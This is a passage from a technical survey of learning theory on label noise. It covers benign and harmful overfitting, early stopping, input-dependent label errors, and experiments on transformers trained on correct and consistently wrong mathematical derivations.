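Meng and colleagues point out that earlier results for linear logistic regression and for two-layer leaky ReLU networks lead to the same condition on $R$. The leaky ReLU theorem in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* also makes almost the same assumptions as the theorem of Kou and colleagues, including a minimum signal length and a small flip rate.

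Most of the linear theory leaves out the bias term, a constant that practical classifiers add to their output. Kondo added it to the framework of *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*. A bias is equivalent to giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, so all the noise vectors share a component and are slightly less perpendicular. The proof needs them to be nearly perpendicular so that fitting one wrong label has little effect on the output for other inputs. The shared component matters less when the noise vectors are long, because it is then a smaller fraction of each vector.

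If the noise has the same size in every direction, the other assumptions already make the vectors long enough, but $\|\mu\|$ must still be well above $(d/n)^{1/4}$ for $\sigma = 1$, or equivalently $R$ well above 1. If a few directions carry most of the noise, the bias can raise the dimension that the proof requires. For flipped labels, this extra requirement is proportional to $1/p$, so it gets stricter as the labels get cleaner, although correct labels need only a milder condition. This looks like an artifact of the proof technique, which Kondo allows may be the case.

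### Hinge loss and its third outcome

The argument so far has relied on the logistic loss, which gives every example a positive loss weight. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)$ for a margin $z$, has a loss weight of 1 below a margin of 1 and 0 above it. The ratio between two examples' loss weights can therefore be infinite, so balance is no longer automatic.

*Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (George, Murray and colleagues, 2023) instead counts the updates each neuron receives from clean and from mislabelled examples. Each input has length 1 and is the sum of a signal and a perpendicular noise vector. The signal's share of the squared length is $h$, which is about $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ when the signal is weak. There are $n$ examples per class, $k$ of them mislabelled. The table leaves out constants.

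| Signal share $h$ | Clean training examples | Mislabelled training examples | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1/\sqrt{nd}$ | fitted | fitted | at least 1/8 |
| Between $\sqrt{\log n/d}$ and $1/n$ | fitted | fitted | near 0 |
| Between $1/n$ and $1/k$ | fitted | not fitted | near 0 |

In this table, the boundary $h = 1/\sqrt{nd}$ corresponds to $R = 1$, where predictions become useful. The boundary $h = 1/n$ corresponds to $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1$, where the signal becomes strong enough to stop the network from fitting wrong labels.

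In the last row, the network outputs exactly zero on every mislabelled example. The neurons of the observed class don't respond because the example's signal points away from them, and the neurons of the true class stop responding during training. Once no neurons respond to the example, it no longer affects training. This outcome depends on signal and noise sharing one vector. In the two-patch model, a neuron can respond to the noise patch without responding to the signal patch.

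The proof for weak signals uses the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, which makes the difference $f(x) - f(-x)$ a linear function of $x$. If this difference has the wrong sign, the network must misclassify either $x$ or $-x$. When the memorised noise outweighs the signal in the weights, the sign is wrong with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ and $d$ grow. A perfect classifier exists for this data whenever $h$ is positive, so the errors are due to training alone.

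George and colleagues note that this result holds for any number of wrong labels. By the swap symmetry, it therefore also bounds the error from above. Below the threshold, the clean test error must lie between 1/8 and 7/8, so even a large majority of wrong labels can't make the network reliably wrong.

Their theorems don't cover signal shares between the first two rows, where $R$ runs from about 1 to $n\log n$. According to their comparison with earlier work, proofs for the logistic loss cover values of $R$ much closer to 1.

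### Transformers and the stricter condition

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine the parts of an input by attention, which gives each part a learned weight. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer for images, with one attention layer and one fixed linear layer. Each input has one signal patch and several noise patches, and all labels are correct. During training, an adversary shifts every patch by up to a fixed distance in whichever direction raises the loss most.

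If that distance is small compared with $\|\mu\|$, and $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of order 1, the training loss goes to zero and the clean test error is at most $\exp(-C\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2)$ for a constant $C$. For larger shifts, up to the order of $\|\mu\|$, attention learns almost nothing and the model behaves like a linear one. It can still predict well, but the theorem then requires a larger $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

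This condition is stricter than the one on $R$. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, it requires a signal of length 10 instead of 3.2. The condition is sufficient for good predictions but may not be necessary, so it does not show that transformers need stronger signals. The theorem also does not cover flipped labels.

| Model and loss | Flipped labels | Sufficient for good predictions | Proof of failure for small $R$ |
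|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, logistic (Kou and colleagues) | yes | $R$ large | yes |
| ReLU network on XOR data, logistic (Meng and colleagues) | yes | $R$ large | yes |
| Linear max-margin with bias (Kondo) | yes | $R$ large | no |
| ReLU network, hinge (George and colleagues) | yes | $R$ above about $n\log n$ | yes |
| Vision transformer, adversarial logistic (Zhang and colleagues) | no | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least of order 1 | no |

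### Why more data is not always enough

The theorem requires $d$ to exceed $n^2$, so for a fixed $d$ it stops applying once $n$ reaches $\sqrt{d}$. It therefore doesn't show that enough data will make any overfitting benign, even though $R$ grows in proportion to $n$ when $d$ is fixed.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies functions in a fixed dimension that fit noisy numerical labels exactly and are nearly as smooth as such a fit allows. For a certain range of smoothness measures, the expected loss of these functions stays above the best possible value by at least a fixed amount, however large the sample.

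This happens because a smooth function that passes through a wrong label must also be wrong in a small region around it. As $n$ grows, each region shrinks roughly like $1/n$, but the number of wrong labels grows like $n$, so together the regions keep a constant share of the space. In very high dimensions, a new example almost never lands close to a training example, so the memorised errors do little harm. The result is about smooth functions in general, not networks trained by gradient descent, but here too predictions go wrong around the memorised labels without the overall rule reversing.

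## Strong signals: learned first, then joined by memorised errors

When the signal is weak relative to the input noise, a network fits each example mainly through that example's own noise, so it fits right and wrong labels at nearly the same speed. When the signal is stronger, the network fits the right labels first. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* analyses the two-patch model when $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is of constant order, so the signal adds about as much to a training example's margin as the example's own noise does. In this setting, the network first learns the signal and predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. It later memorises the wrong labels without reversing the signal.

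### Why the loss weights no longer balance

In the setting of Kou and colleagues, $\gamma$ is small, so the margins of clean and mislabelled examples, about $\rho + \gamma$ and $\rho - \gamma$, are close and automatic balance holds. When the signal is strong, the gap of $2\gamma$ makes the loss weights unequal. With $\gamma = 2$ and almost no memorisation, a clean example has a loss weight of about 0.12 and a mislabelled one about 0.88. Han and colleagues therefore had to analyse the two groups separately.

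Their other conditions resemble those of Kou and colleagues, including a dimension $d$ above $n^2$. These conditions make $R = (d/n)(n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)^2$ at least of order $n$. This is far above the level where predictions on new examples become useful, so the signal is strong enough. The open question is how the mislabelled examples affect it.

### Stage I: the network overrules the wrong labels

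After one step, the linear model tends to predict the true class of its mislabelled examples if $(1-2p)\,n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above 1. The theorem is a stricter version of this for the ReLU network. After a number of steps proportional to $nm/(\eta\sigma^2 d)$, three things hold at once:

- The signal coefficient of every neuron exceeds every memorisation coefficient.
- The network gives every clean example its observed label.
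- The network gives every mislabelled example its true class.

The constants are again very conservative. The values Han and colleagues choose to complete the proof require $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be above about 5.2 and the flip rates to be below about 0.6%.

### Stage II: memorisation catches up

By now the network fits the clean examples well, and the mislabelled ones have the larger loss weights. They use this advantage in two ways, by raising their own memorisation coefficients and by pushing $\gamma$ down. Han and colleagues prove that the training loss still falls below any chosen positive number. At that point the network fits all the clean examples, and for at least a constant fraction of the mislabelled ones $\rho$ has overtaken $\gamma$, so the network predicts the wrong label. (Once the average loss is low enough, this must again be true of all of them.)

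Han and colleagues show that $\gamma$ never becomes negative if the flip rates are small enough. Their argument relies on the same feedback that protects the signal when there is no input noise. As $\gamma$ falls, the imbalance in the loss weights that pushes it down disappears before $\gamma$ reaches zero. They don't prove that $\gamma$ stays above some fixed positive level late in training.

A short calculation suggests that it does. Suppose all clean examples share one memorisation coefficient and all mislabelled examples share another. The mislabelled examples have memorised at least as much as the clean ones, because their margins were smaller, so the ratio of their loss weight to the clean one is at most $e^{2\gamma}$. The signal can shrink only if that ratio exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which requires

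$$\gamma > \tfrac12\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With small steps, $\gamma$ therefore cannot drop back below this level after rising above it. The level is 1.1 at $p = 0.1$, 0.42 at $p = 0.3$ and 0.10 at $p = 0.45$, and it is positive for every flip rate below one half.

The table shows the whole course of training in the simplified linear model from the discussion of loss weights, with $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 20$, $p = 0.1$ and the same units of time as before.

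| Time | $\gamma$ | $\rho$, clean | $\rho$, mislabelled | Prediction for mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | true class |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | true class |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | true class |
| 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | undecided |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 | observed label |

The signal grows mostly before time 1, but the mislabelled examples don't cancel it in their own margins until time 3.5. The ratio of loss weights peaks at about 8.1, just below the limit of 9, so with small steps $\gamma$ grows more slowly but never falls.

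### The stages in simulation and in photographs

In simulations with the same values of $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ and $p$, Han and colleagues trained the ReLU network for 200 steps of gradient descent on 100 examples, with the signal of length 20 in 2,000 dimensions described earlier. Early on, the largest signal coefficient was well above the largest memorisation coefficient, and the share of mislabelled examples to which the network gave their wrong label fell to zero. Memorisation of the mislabelled examples then overtook the signal, and that share rose again. When they trained a network on correct labels only, the signal stayed ahead throughout. The stages appeared even though the flip rate was far above the proof's limit and there were fewer dimensions than the theorem requires.

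They also trained a VGG network, a standard deep image classifier, on the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the wrong labels again dropped and then climbed to 100%. To see what the network relied on, they used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. In the first and 41st passes through the data, the important pixels traced wings and the outlines of cars. By the 81st and 121st, they were scattered and included parts of the background.

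### What the memorised errors cost on new inputs

Under the theorem's late error bound, the clean test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, or 5% when both are 10%. The bound applies to unusual test inputs, each of which combines a signal patch with a noise patch $\xi_i + \zeta$, where $\xi_i$ comes from a randomly chosen training example and $\zeta$ is fresh noise. Han and colleagues intend the reused part to represent spurious features, such as backgrounds that recur in training and test images but have no causal link to the class.

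The last row of the table shows where the 5% comes from. One test input in ten has the same noise as a mislabelled example, and in half of these cases the memorised label is the opposite of the input's true class. The memorised response of 4.3 then outweighs the signal of 3.0, so the prediction is wrong. Noise from a clean example contributes only 0.6, which is too little to change the prediction.

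An ordinary test input has only fresh noise. In the linear model with 100 examples and 2,000 dimensions, the network's response to a patch of fresh noise has a standard deviation of about 0.34. The signal of 3.0 is almost nine standard deviations above zero, so the network is almost never wrong on ordinary inputs, even though it has memorised all its wrong labels and is wrong on about 5% of inputs that include noise from training. The proof of the late bound shows that responses to fresh noise are small, so any positive lower limit on $\gamma$ that exceeded them would make predictions on ordinary inputs reliable.

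Real photographs probably fall between these cases, since backgrounds recur. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, test accuracy was lower with flipped labels than without them throughout training, so memorisation late in training can't be the only reason for the gap.

### Stopping early and discarding high losses

If training stops at the end of Stage I, the clean test error is at most $e^{-d/(C'n)}$ for some constant $C'$, even on inputs that reuse training noise. This works because $\gamma$ still exceeds every memorisation coefficient, so no single reused patch can outweigh the signal. Nobody can compute the right stopping time for a real dataset, so Han and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy on held-out examples peaks. If labels are flipped at random with probability below one half, held-out examples with noisy labels would also work, because a network with lower noisy error also has lower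 clean error.

The end of Stage I is also a good time to look for wrong labels, because every clean example then has a loss of at most $\log 2$ (about 0.69) and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least that much. This threshold is the logistic loss at a margin of zero, so filtering by it means discarding every example whose label differs from the network's prediction.

This cutoff works only while the network predicts the true labels of mislabelled examples, which in the table lasts until time 3.5. By time 10, a mislabelled example has a loss of about 0.22, well below the cutoff but still above the 0.03 of a clean example, so ranking examples by loss works for longer than a fixed cutoff. With a weak signal, there may be no suitable moment, because the network starts to memorise the wrong labels at once. By the swap symmetry, at a flip rate of 90% the rule keeps the wrong labels and discards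 the correct ones.

### Clean examples come first in other models too

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a similar result for clustered data and squared loss. The clusters are tight, all members of a cluster have the same true class, and an adversary may corrupt a limited share of the labels in each cluster. For two classes labelled $-1$ and $+1$, the limit is one quarter. After a fixed number of steps, a wide two-layer network predicts the true class of every input close to a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

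Members of a cluster look almost alike, so a small change in the weights can move the output for a whole cluster, but separating one member from its neighbours takes a much larger change. The network therefore starts by fitting something like the average label of each cluster. With 25% wrong labels, that average is still 0.5 in the true direction. Li and colleagues also proved that a network must move far from its starting weights before it can fit the wrong labels. In their experiments on handwritten digits, early stopping recovered nearly all the true training labels even when they had corrupted half of them.

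Neither argument needs a linear rule. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Random Feature Amplification*, studied an XOR problem with four clusters, centred at $\pm\mu_1$ for class $+1$ and at $\pm\mu_2$ for class $-1$, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ perpendicular. The noise around each centre is small compared with the distance between the centres. At random starting weights, most neurons' weight vectors are very slightly aligned with one of the centres. A single large step of gradient descent makes this alignment strong, and further steps lengthen the weight vectors and remove these neurons' response to the opposite centre.

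If the flip rate is below a constant, the network gives every training example its true class, including the mislabelled ones, at a stopping time that depends only on the step size. The noisy test error exceeds the flip rate by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$. This bound covers ordinary test inputs, unlike the early-stopping bound of Han and colleagues, which covers reused noise. The theorem does not cover later training, but in a two-dimensional example from Frei and colleagues, with 5,000 points and 15% flips, the network still had not fitted any of the wrong labels after 3,000 steps. Memorising a wrong label is hard in this example because, with so many points in only two dimensions, correctly labelled neighbours surround it.

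In all three settings, the clean examples of a class share a signal that the network can learn from the start of training. If that signal is hard to find at first, the clean examples lose their advantage.

### An arithmetic task where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data and gave a chosen share of these a random wrong answer. Each training step used the whole training set. In the first few hundred steps, accuracy on the wrong answers rose earlier than accuracy on the right ones. The difference was modest, but it appeared in small and large networks and with several training algorithms, and it was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

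The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the rule isn't visible from the start, and early in training the network has to memorise the right answers along with the wrong ones. On such tasks, networks often memorise the training set long before they can answer new questions, a delay that researchers call grokking.

That explains why the clean examples lose their lead, but not why they fall behind. Liu and Lu look at the gradients for an answer. Let $g_c$ and $g_w$ be the total gradients of the clean and the mislabelled examples, and $n_c$ and $n_w$ their numbers. A small step lowers the average losses of the two groups at rates proportional to

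$$\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_w)}{n_c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{g_w\cdot(g_c+g_w)}{n_w}.$$

They found that $g_c\cdot g_w$ was negative at the start of training, so the groups partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive. They argue that the mislabelled group improves faster per example because it is smaller. They expect the effect to weaken or vanish with small batches, because each step then contains different wrong answers.

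Group size can't be the whole explanation. If all the examples had perpendicular gradients of equal length, the two rates would be equal for groups of any size. When $g_c\cdot g_w$ is negative, it lowers the per-example rate more for the smaller group.

The structure of the addition table may be another reason. If one number is fixed, each choice of the other gives a different sum, so two clean examples with the same number in the same position never have the same answer. A mislabelled example can match another example in both number and answer. At a flip rate $p$, it has on average about one such match in the training data, while a clean example has only about $p$. A network that hasn't found the rule can use these matches, and they favor the wrong answers most when $p$ is small, which fits the observed pattern. This is only a counting argument, and an experiment would be needed to confirm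 it.

Liu and Lu report the same order on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. With 5% of the labels corrupted, the network's accuracy after one full-batch step was 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the clean ones. A network with 2.86% accuracy predicts a wrong digit about 97% of the time, and a random wrong label matches that digit one time in nine, so chance alone gives 10.8% accuracy on the wrong labels. After the second step, accuracy was 46% on the clean labels and had fallen to 6.5% on the wrong ones. On the arithmetic task, chance agreement with a wrong answer is below 1%, so it can't account for the result there.

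The arithmetic networks learned the rule even though they fitted the wrong answers first. In networks that solve modular addition, each neuron's weights usually rise and fall at a regular frequency as the input number increases. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Even after training with 80% wrong answers, the filtered network was almost perfect on new pairs, and the part they removed contained most of the memorised errors. The correct answer is still by far the most common at that rate, because the wrong answers are spread over 112 alternatives. They applied a similar filter to a transformer that had fitted all its training labels. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong training labels it reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%.

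## Wrong labels that follow a rule

A network can do little with random errors except memorise them one by one. In the modular addition task, the network still learned the rule when 80% of the answers were wrong, because the wrong answers had nothing in common. Many real errors have a common cause, such as a confusing kind of image, a badly briefed annotator or a mistaken formula. The network can then learn the error as a pattern, even if most labels in the whole dataset are correct.

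If the flip probability depends on the input, the network can learn the truth for some inputs and its negation for others. If an adversary chooses which labels to flip, up to a fixed fraction, the errors can sit wherever they move the learned boundary most. And if every wrong answer comes from one false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$, the network can learn that rule alongside the correct one. (An automatic grader that accepts one particular kind of wrong answer creates errors like this too.)

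### A group with reversed labels

Suppose a quarter of the photographs in a dataset of cats and dogs come from a website that prints its logo in the corner, and the person who labelled those photographs had the "cat" and "dog" keys swapped. Labels are wrong for 96% of the photographs with the logo and 8% of the rest, so the overall flip rate is $0.25 \times 0.96 + 0.75 \times 0.08 = 0.30$.

| Learned rule | Noisy test error | Clean test error |
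|---|---|---|
| Truth everywhere | 30% | 0% |
| Negation everywhere | 70% | 100% |
| Truth without the logo, negation with it | 7% | 25% |

A flexible learner with enough data learns the mixed rule, because that rule fits the observed labels best. More data from the same sources makes this more certain. The swap symmetry now applies inside the group, because the photographs with the logo look exactly like data in which the true rule is reversed and 4% of the labels are wrong. A trusted label from outside the group doesn't help tell these two cases apart.

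The formula $p + (1-2p)e$ gives a noisy error of 40% for the mixed rule, but the actual noisy error is 7% because the flips here depend on the input. If 30% of the labels were flipped at random, the expected noisy error would be at least 30%. So if an audit finds that 30% of labels are wrong and a network reaches 7% error on held-out noisy labels, the labelling mistakes must be predictable from the inputs.

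A two-layer ReLU network can learn the mixed rule. Let the signal patch be $y\mu + g\nu$, where $g$ is $-1$ for photographs with the logo and $+1$ for the others, and $\nu$ is perpendicular to $\mu$ and equally long. The observed label is then mostly $+1$ on the patches $\pm(\mu+\nu)$ and mostly $-1$ on $\pm(\mu-\nu)$. Apart from the unequal group sizes, this is the XOR problem described earlier, which such networks can learn by gradient descent. (If the logo is faint, $\nu$ is short and the patches $\mu+\nu$ and $\mu-\nu$ are almost parallel. The network would then probably follow the 70% majority in both groups at first and separate them later.)

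A linear classifier cannot solve XOR. Cats and dogs are equally common in both groups, so $\nu$ alone is useless for predicting the label, and the classifier relies on $\mu$. The overall majority of the labels determines how it uses $\mu$, and its predictions match the true labels in both groups. The restriction to linear models helps here, whereas in Long and Servedio's counterexample a restriction prevented the model from learning the true labels, which a richer model could have learned.

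When most labels are correct, the best predictor of the observed labels matches the true signal if the flips are random, but it can be wrong on most inputs if the flips depend on the input. It gives the wrong label wherever the flip probability is above one half, so an overall flip rate $p$ can reverse its predictions on a fraction of almost $2p$ of all inputs. Above $p = 0.25$, that can be more than half of them. For example, if 55% of the labels are wrong on 54% of the inputs and none are wrong elsewhere, the overall flip rate is just under 30%, but the best predictor is wrong about 54% of new examples.

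### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure the damage separately at each input. Let $\eta_i(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ truly belongs to class $i$, and $\tilde\eta_i(x)$ the probability that its observed label is $i$. The relative signal strength at $x$ is

$$M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)},$$

where $0/0$ counts as infinity. The denominator is the accuracy lost, by true labels, when a classifier predicts class $j$ instead of the likeliest class. The numerator is the same loss by observed labels. If an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its observed label has probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, then $M = (0.6-0.3)/1 = 0.3$.

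With two classes, writing $\eta$ and $\tilde\eta$ for the probabilities of class $+1$, the definition becomes

$$M(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12}{\eta(x) - \tfrac12},\; 0\right\}.$$

Random flips at a rate $p$ below one half give $M = 1-2p$ at every input, which is also the factor by which they shrink the signal in the first training step. In the photograph example, $M$ is 0.84 for photographs without the logo and 0 for those with it. $M$ is 0 wherever the most likely observed label differs from the most likely true label. It can exceed 1 when the true class is uncertain but the labellers nearly always choose the more likely class.

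Relative signal strength does not depend on the signal length $\|\mu\|$, despite its name. Doubling $\|\mu\|$ makes the classes easier to tell apart in the input noise but leaves $M$ at $1-2p$. For the photographs with the logo, a longer $\mu$ would only help the network learn the reversed rule from fewer examples.

The measure leads directly to a bound on clean error. At an input where $M$ exceeds some level $\kappa$, a prediction that loses an amount $c$ of accuracy by true labels loses at least $\kappa c$ by observed labels. At all other inputs the loss is at most 1. For any classifier and any $\kappa > 0$, therefore,

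$$\text{excess clean error} \le P(M \le \kappa) + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,(\text{excess noisy error}),$$

where "excess" means the amount above the best possible error for that kind of label.

Now let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of inputs on which $M$ may be $\kappa$ or less. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that ignores the problem and picks, from some family of classifiers, the one with the fewest errors on the noisy labels. If the family has complexity $V$ and contains the best predictor of the observed labels, the learner's expected excess clean error after $n$ examples is at most about

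$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. With $K$ classes, every learner faces some problem of this type on which its expected excess error is at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \frac{\text{constant}}{\kappa\sqrt n}.$$

For the photographs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and $\kappa$ can be just below 0.84. With unlimited data, the upper bound is 25%, which equals the clean error of the mixed rule. The lower bound is 12.5%, which a learner could reach by guessing at random on the photographs with the logo, if it were told that their labels were unreliable. These bounds apply to choosing the best classifier from a limited family, and don't cover a large network that goes on to memorise individual labels.

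Human labelling errors may do less damage than the errors in the photograph example. Zhu and colleagues estimated $M$ for CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people. They trained one linear classifier on the original labels and another on the human ones, then compared the predicted probabilities. In the noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, but they estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4% of the images. The estimated share of images with $M \le \kappa$ stays below $0.04 + 1.49\,\kappa^{1.35}$. Under a condition of this form, their theory still gives an excess error of at most 4% in the limit, but the rest of the bound shrinks like $n^{-0.29}$ instead of $n^{-0.5}$.

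### Flips far from the boundary

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, by Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, reports that wrong labels do more harm deep inside a class than on ambiguous inputs near the boundary between classes. Flips concentrated deep inside a class can create a new boundary, while flips near an existing boundary can move it only a little because the observed labels there are already mixed.

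In one experiment, a small network was trained on ten Gaussian clusters in the plane with several patterns of label errors. When the inputs furthest from the true boundaries were the most likely to be mislabelled, accuracy fell markedly at error rates of 10% and 20%, far below the 90% tipping point for evenly spread errors.

For photographs, the error probability depended on each picture's distances to the class centres, measured using image fingerprints that place visually similar pictures close together. The table compares these errors with errors that depend only on the class, for a standard image network and five possible wrong classes per true class.

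| Dataset | Wrong labels | Accuracy, errors depend on class | Accuracy, errors depend on image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 66.9% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 47.8% | 39.3% |

The differences are smaller than in the plane, perhaps because a fingerprint of shapes only roughly predicts what is easy or hard for the network to learn.

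### Guarantees against an adversary

An adversary can use any of these patterns, so a guarantee has to hold for the worst one. Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) proved such a guarantee for two-layer leaky ReLU networks in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*. It applies to stochastic gradient descent that updates the weights on one new example at a time, and it holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights.

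Let OPT be the lowest noisy error that any linear classifier can achieve. If the true rule is linear, OPT is at most the fraction of labels that the adversary flips. At some step during training, the network's expected noisy error is at most of the following order, up to logarithms:

- $\mathrm{OPT}/\gamma_0$, if every input is at least a distance $\gamma_0$ from the best linear boundary;
- $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$, if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary but do not pile up there, as with Gaussian data.

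Reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% divides the first bound by about four but only halves the second. The clean error is at most the noisy error plus the fraction of flipped labels, so its bounds are of the same order.

The proof compares the overlap between the network's weights and the best linear classifier with the length of the weight vector. The overlap grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ for as long as the error is large, while the length grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. The overlap can't exceed the length, so the error must become small before long.

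A wrong label reduces the overlap in proportion to the input's distance from the boundary, so distant flips are again the most harmful. Correct labels very close to the boundary add almost nothing to the overlap, so the proof counts every input within a distance $\gamma$ of the boundary as adding nothing. For Gaussian data, these inputs make up a share of about $\gamma$, and the flipped labels add about $\mathrm{OPT}/\gamma$. The sum is smallest at $\gamma = \sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$, which is where the square root comes from.

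As with the earlier theorems, the constants are far from practical. For logistic loss and inputs with a gap, the bound is

$$\frac{4}{\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{C}{\gamma_0} + \frac{C}{\gamma_0}\log\frac{1}{\mathrm{OPT}}\right)\mathrm{OPT},$$

where $\alpha$ is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs and $C$ measures how widely the inputs spread. With $\alpha = 0.1$, as in the experiments, and a favourable $C = \gamma_0$, it drops below 50% only when fewer than about 0.15% of the labels are wrong.

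### A reversed band that some networks ignore

Frei and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the photograph example. They drew points from two Gaussian clusters centred at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, with the true class given by the sign of the first coordinate, and removed points within 0.5 of the boundary. They then flipped every label in a band around the boundary and 10% of the labels outside it. In one version, the band extends 2.04 on each side of the boundary and contains about 16% of the points. In total, 25% of the labels are wrong in this version.

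The best predictor of these labels reverses its prediction inside the band. A two-layer leaky ReLU network with 1,000 neurons instead learned an almost straight boundary between the clusters. Its accuracy on the noisy labels was about 75%, matching the best linear classifier. It predicted the true labels correctly almost everywhere, including in the band.

The network had no bias terms, which explains part of this. Without them, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the network must give the same class to $(1,0)$, which is inside the band, and $(3,0)$, which is outside it. But networks with tanh neurons, which don't have this restriction, also learned nearly straight boundaries, so training itself seems to favor the simpler rule here.

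When Frei and colleagues added trainable biases and trained the second layer too, the result depended on the starting weights. With a variance of $1/m$ for $m$ neurons, the network learned to reverse its answer in the band. With the much smaller variance $1/m^4$, it learned a straight boundary again. A network with three hidden layers also learned the reversed band. (The paper describes the deeper network as bias-free, but without biases no leaky ReLU network of any depth can separate $(1,0)$ from $(3,0)$, so it probably had them.)

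Frei and colleagues judge networks by the observed labels, so they count learning the reversed band as a success. If the labels in the band are mistakes, learning them is a failure, and the network with the straight boundary is better. A preference for simple rules helps only when the truth is simpler than the pattern of errors.

### Language models trained on both answers

A false rule can be as simple as the true one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. In one set of runs, each wrong derivation contains a random error. In another, the wrong derivations for a given type of problem all contain the same mistake, such as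 expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$.

Right and wrong answers are equally common for every problem, so neither is in the majority. Any preference must come from what the answers to different problems have in common. Krestnikov measured this preference as the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of the correct answer and every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%. The table gives averages over four runs.

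| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigns more probability to the correct answer than to random errors, but not more than to answers that follow the consistent false rule. The scores in the last two columns are just below 50% because the false derivations are slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability.

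The smaller models show no preference for the truth against random errors. Their low scores are partly an artifact, because small models assign some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. On a related set of problems with no wrong answers, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest model. The size at which the preference appears also depends on the data. On a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution, the preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more and reached 59.4% at 86 million. The false rule again scored about 50% on this corpus.

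A more common test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes the preference look much larger. A model with no preference for the correct answer could give it half the probability and split the other half among twelve wrong ones, about 4% each, and the correct answer would still win every comparison. On this test the 86-million-parameter model chose the correct answer over the random error 87.4% of the time, and even the smallest model did so 71.7% of the time.

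### The withdrawn compression explanation

Krestnikov originally attributed the results to compression. A model can store the true rule once and apply it to every problem, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule takes as little space to store as the true one, so it should do equally well. If this is right, the preference for the truth should increase as the false system gets more complicated.

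The revised paper withdraws the explanation because of two experiments that tested the prediction. In the first, each problem's error came from one of $N$ false rules, chosen at random. Increasing $N$ from 1 to 10 raised the smallest model's pairwise score from 47% to 90%, but its share of probability on the correct answer fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the second, the false result of a multiplication $a \cdot b$ was $a \cdot b$ plus an offset from a table with $L$ entries. As $L$ rose from 1 to 64, the largest model's share of probability on the correct answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with all the wrong answers the table could produce. The apparent gain arose because a model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many wrong answers.

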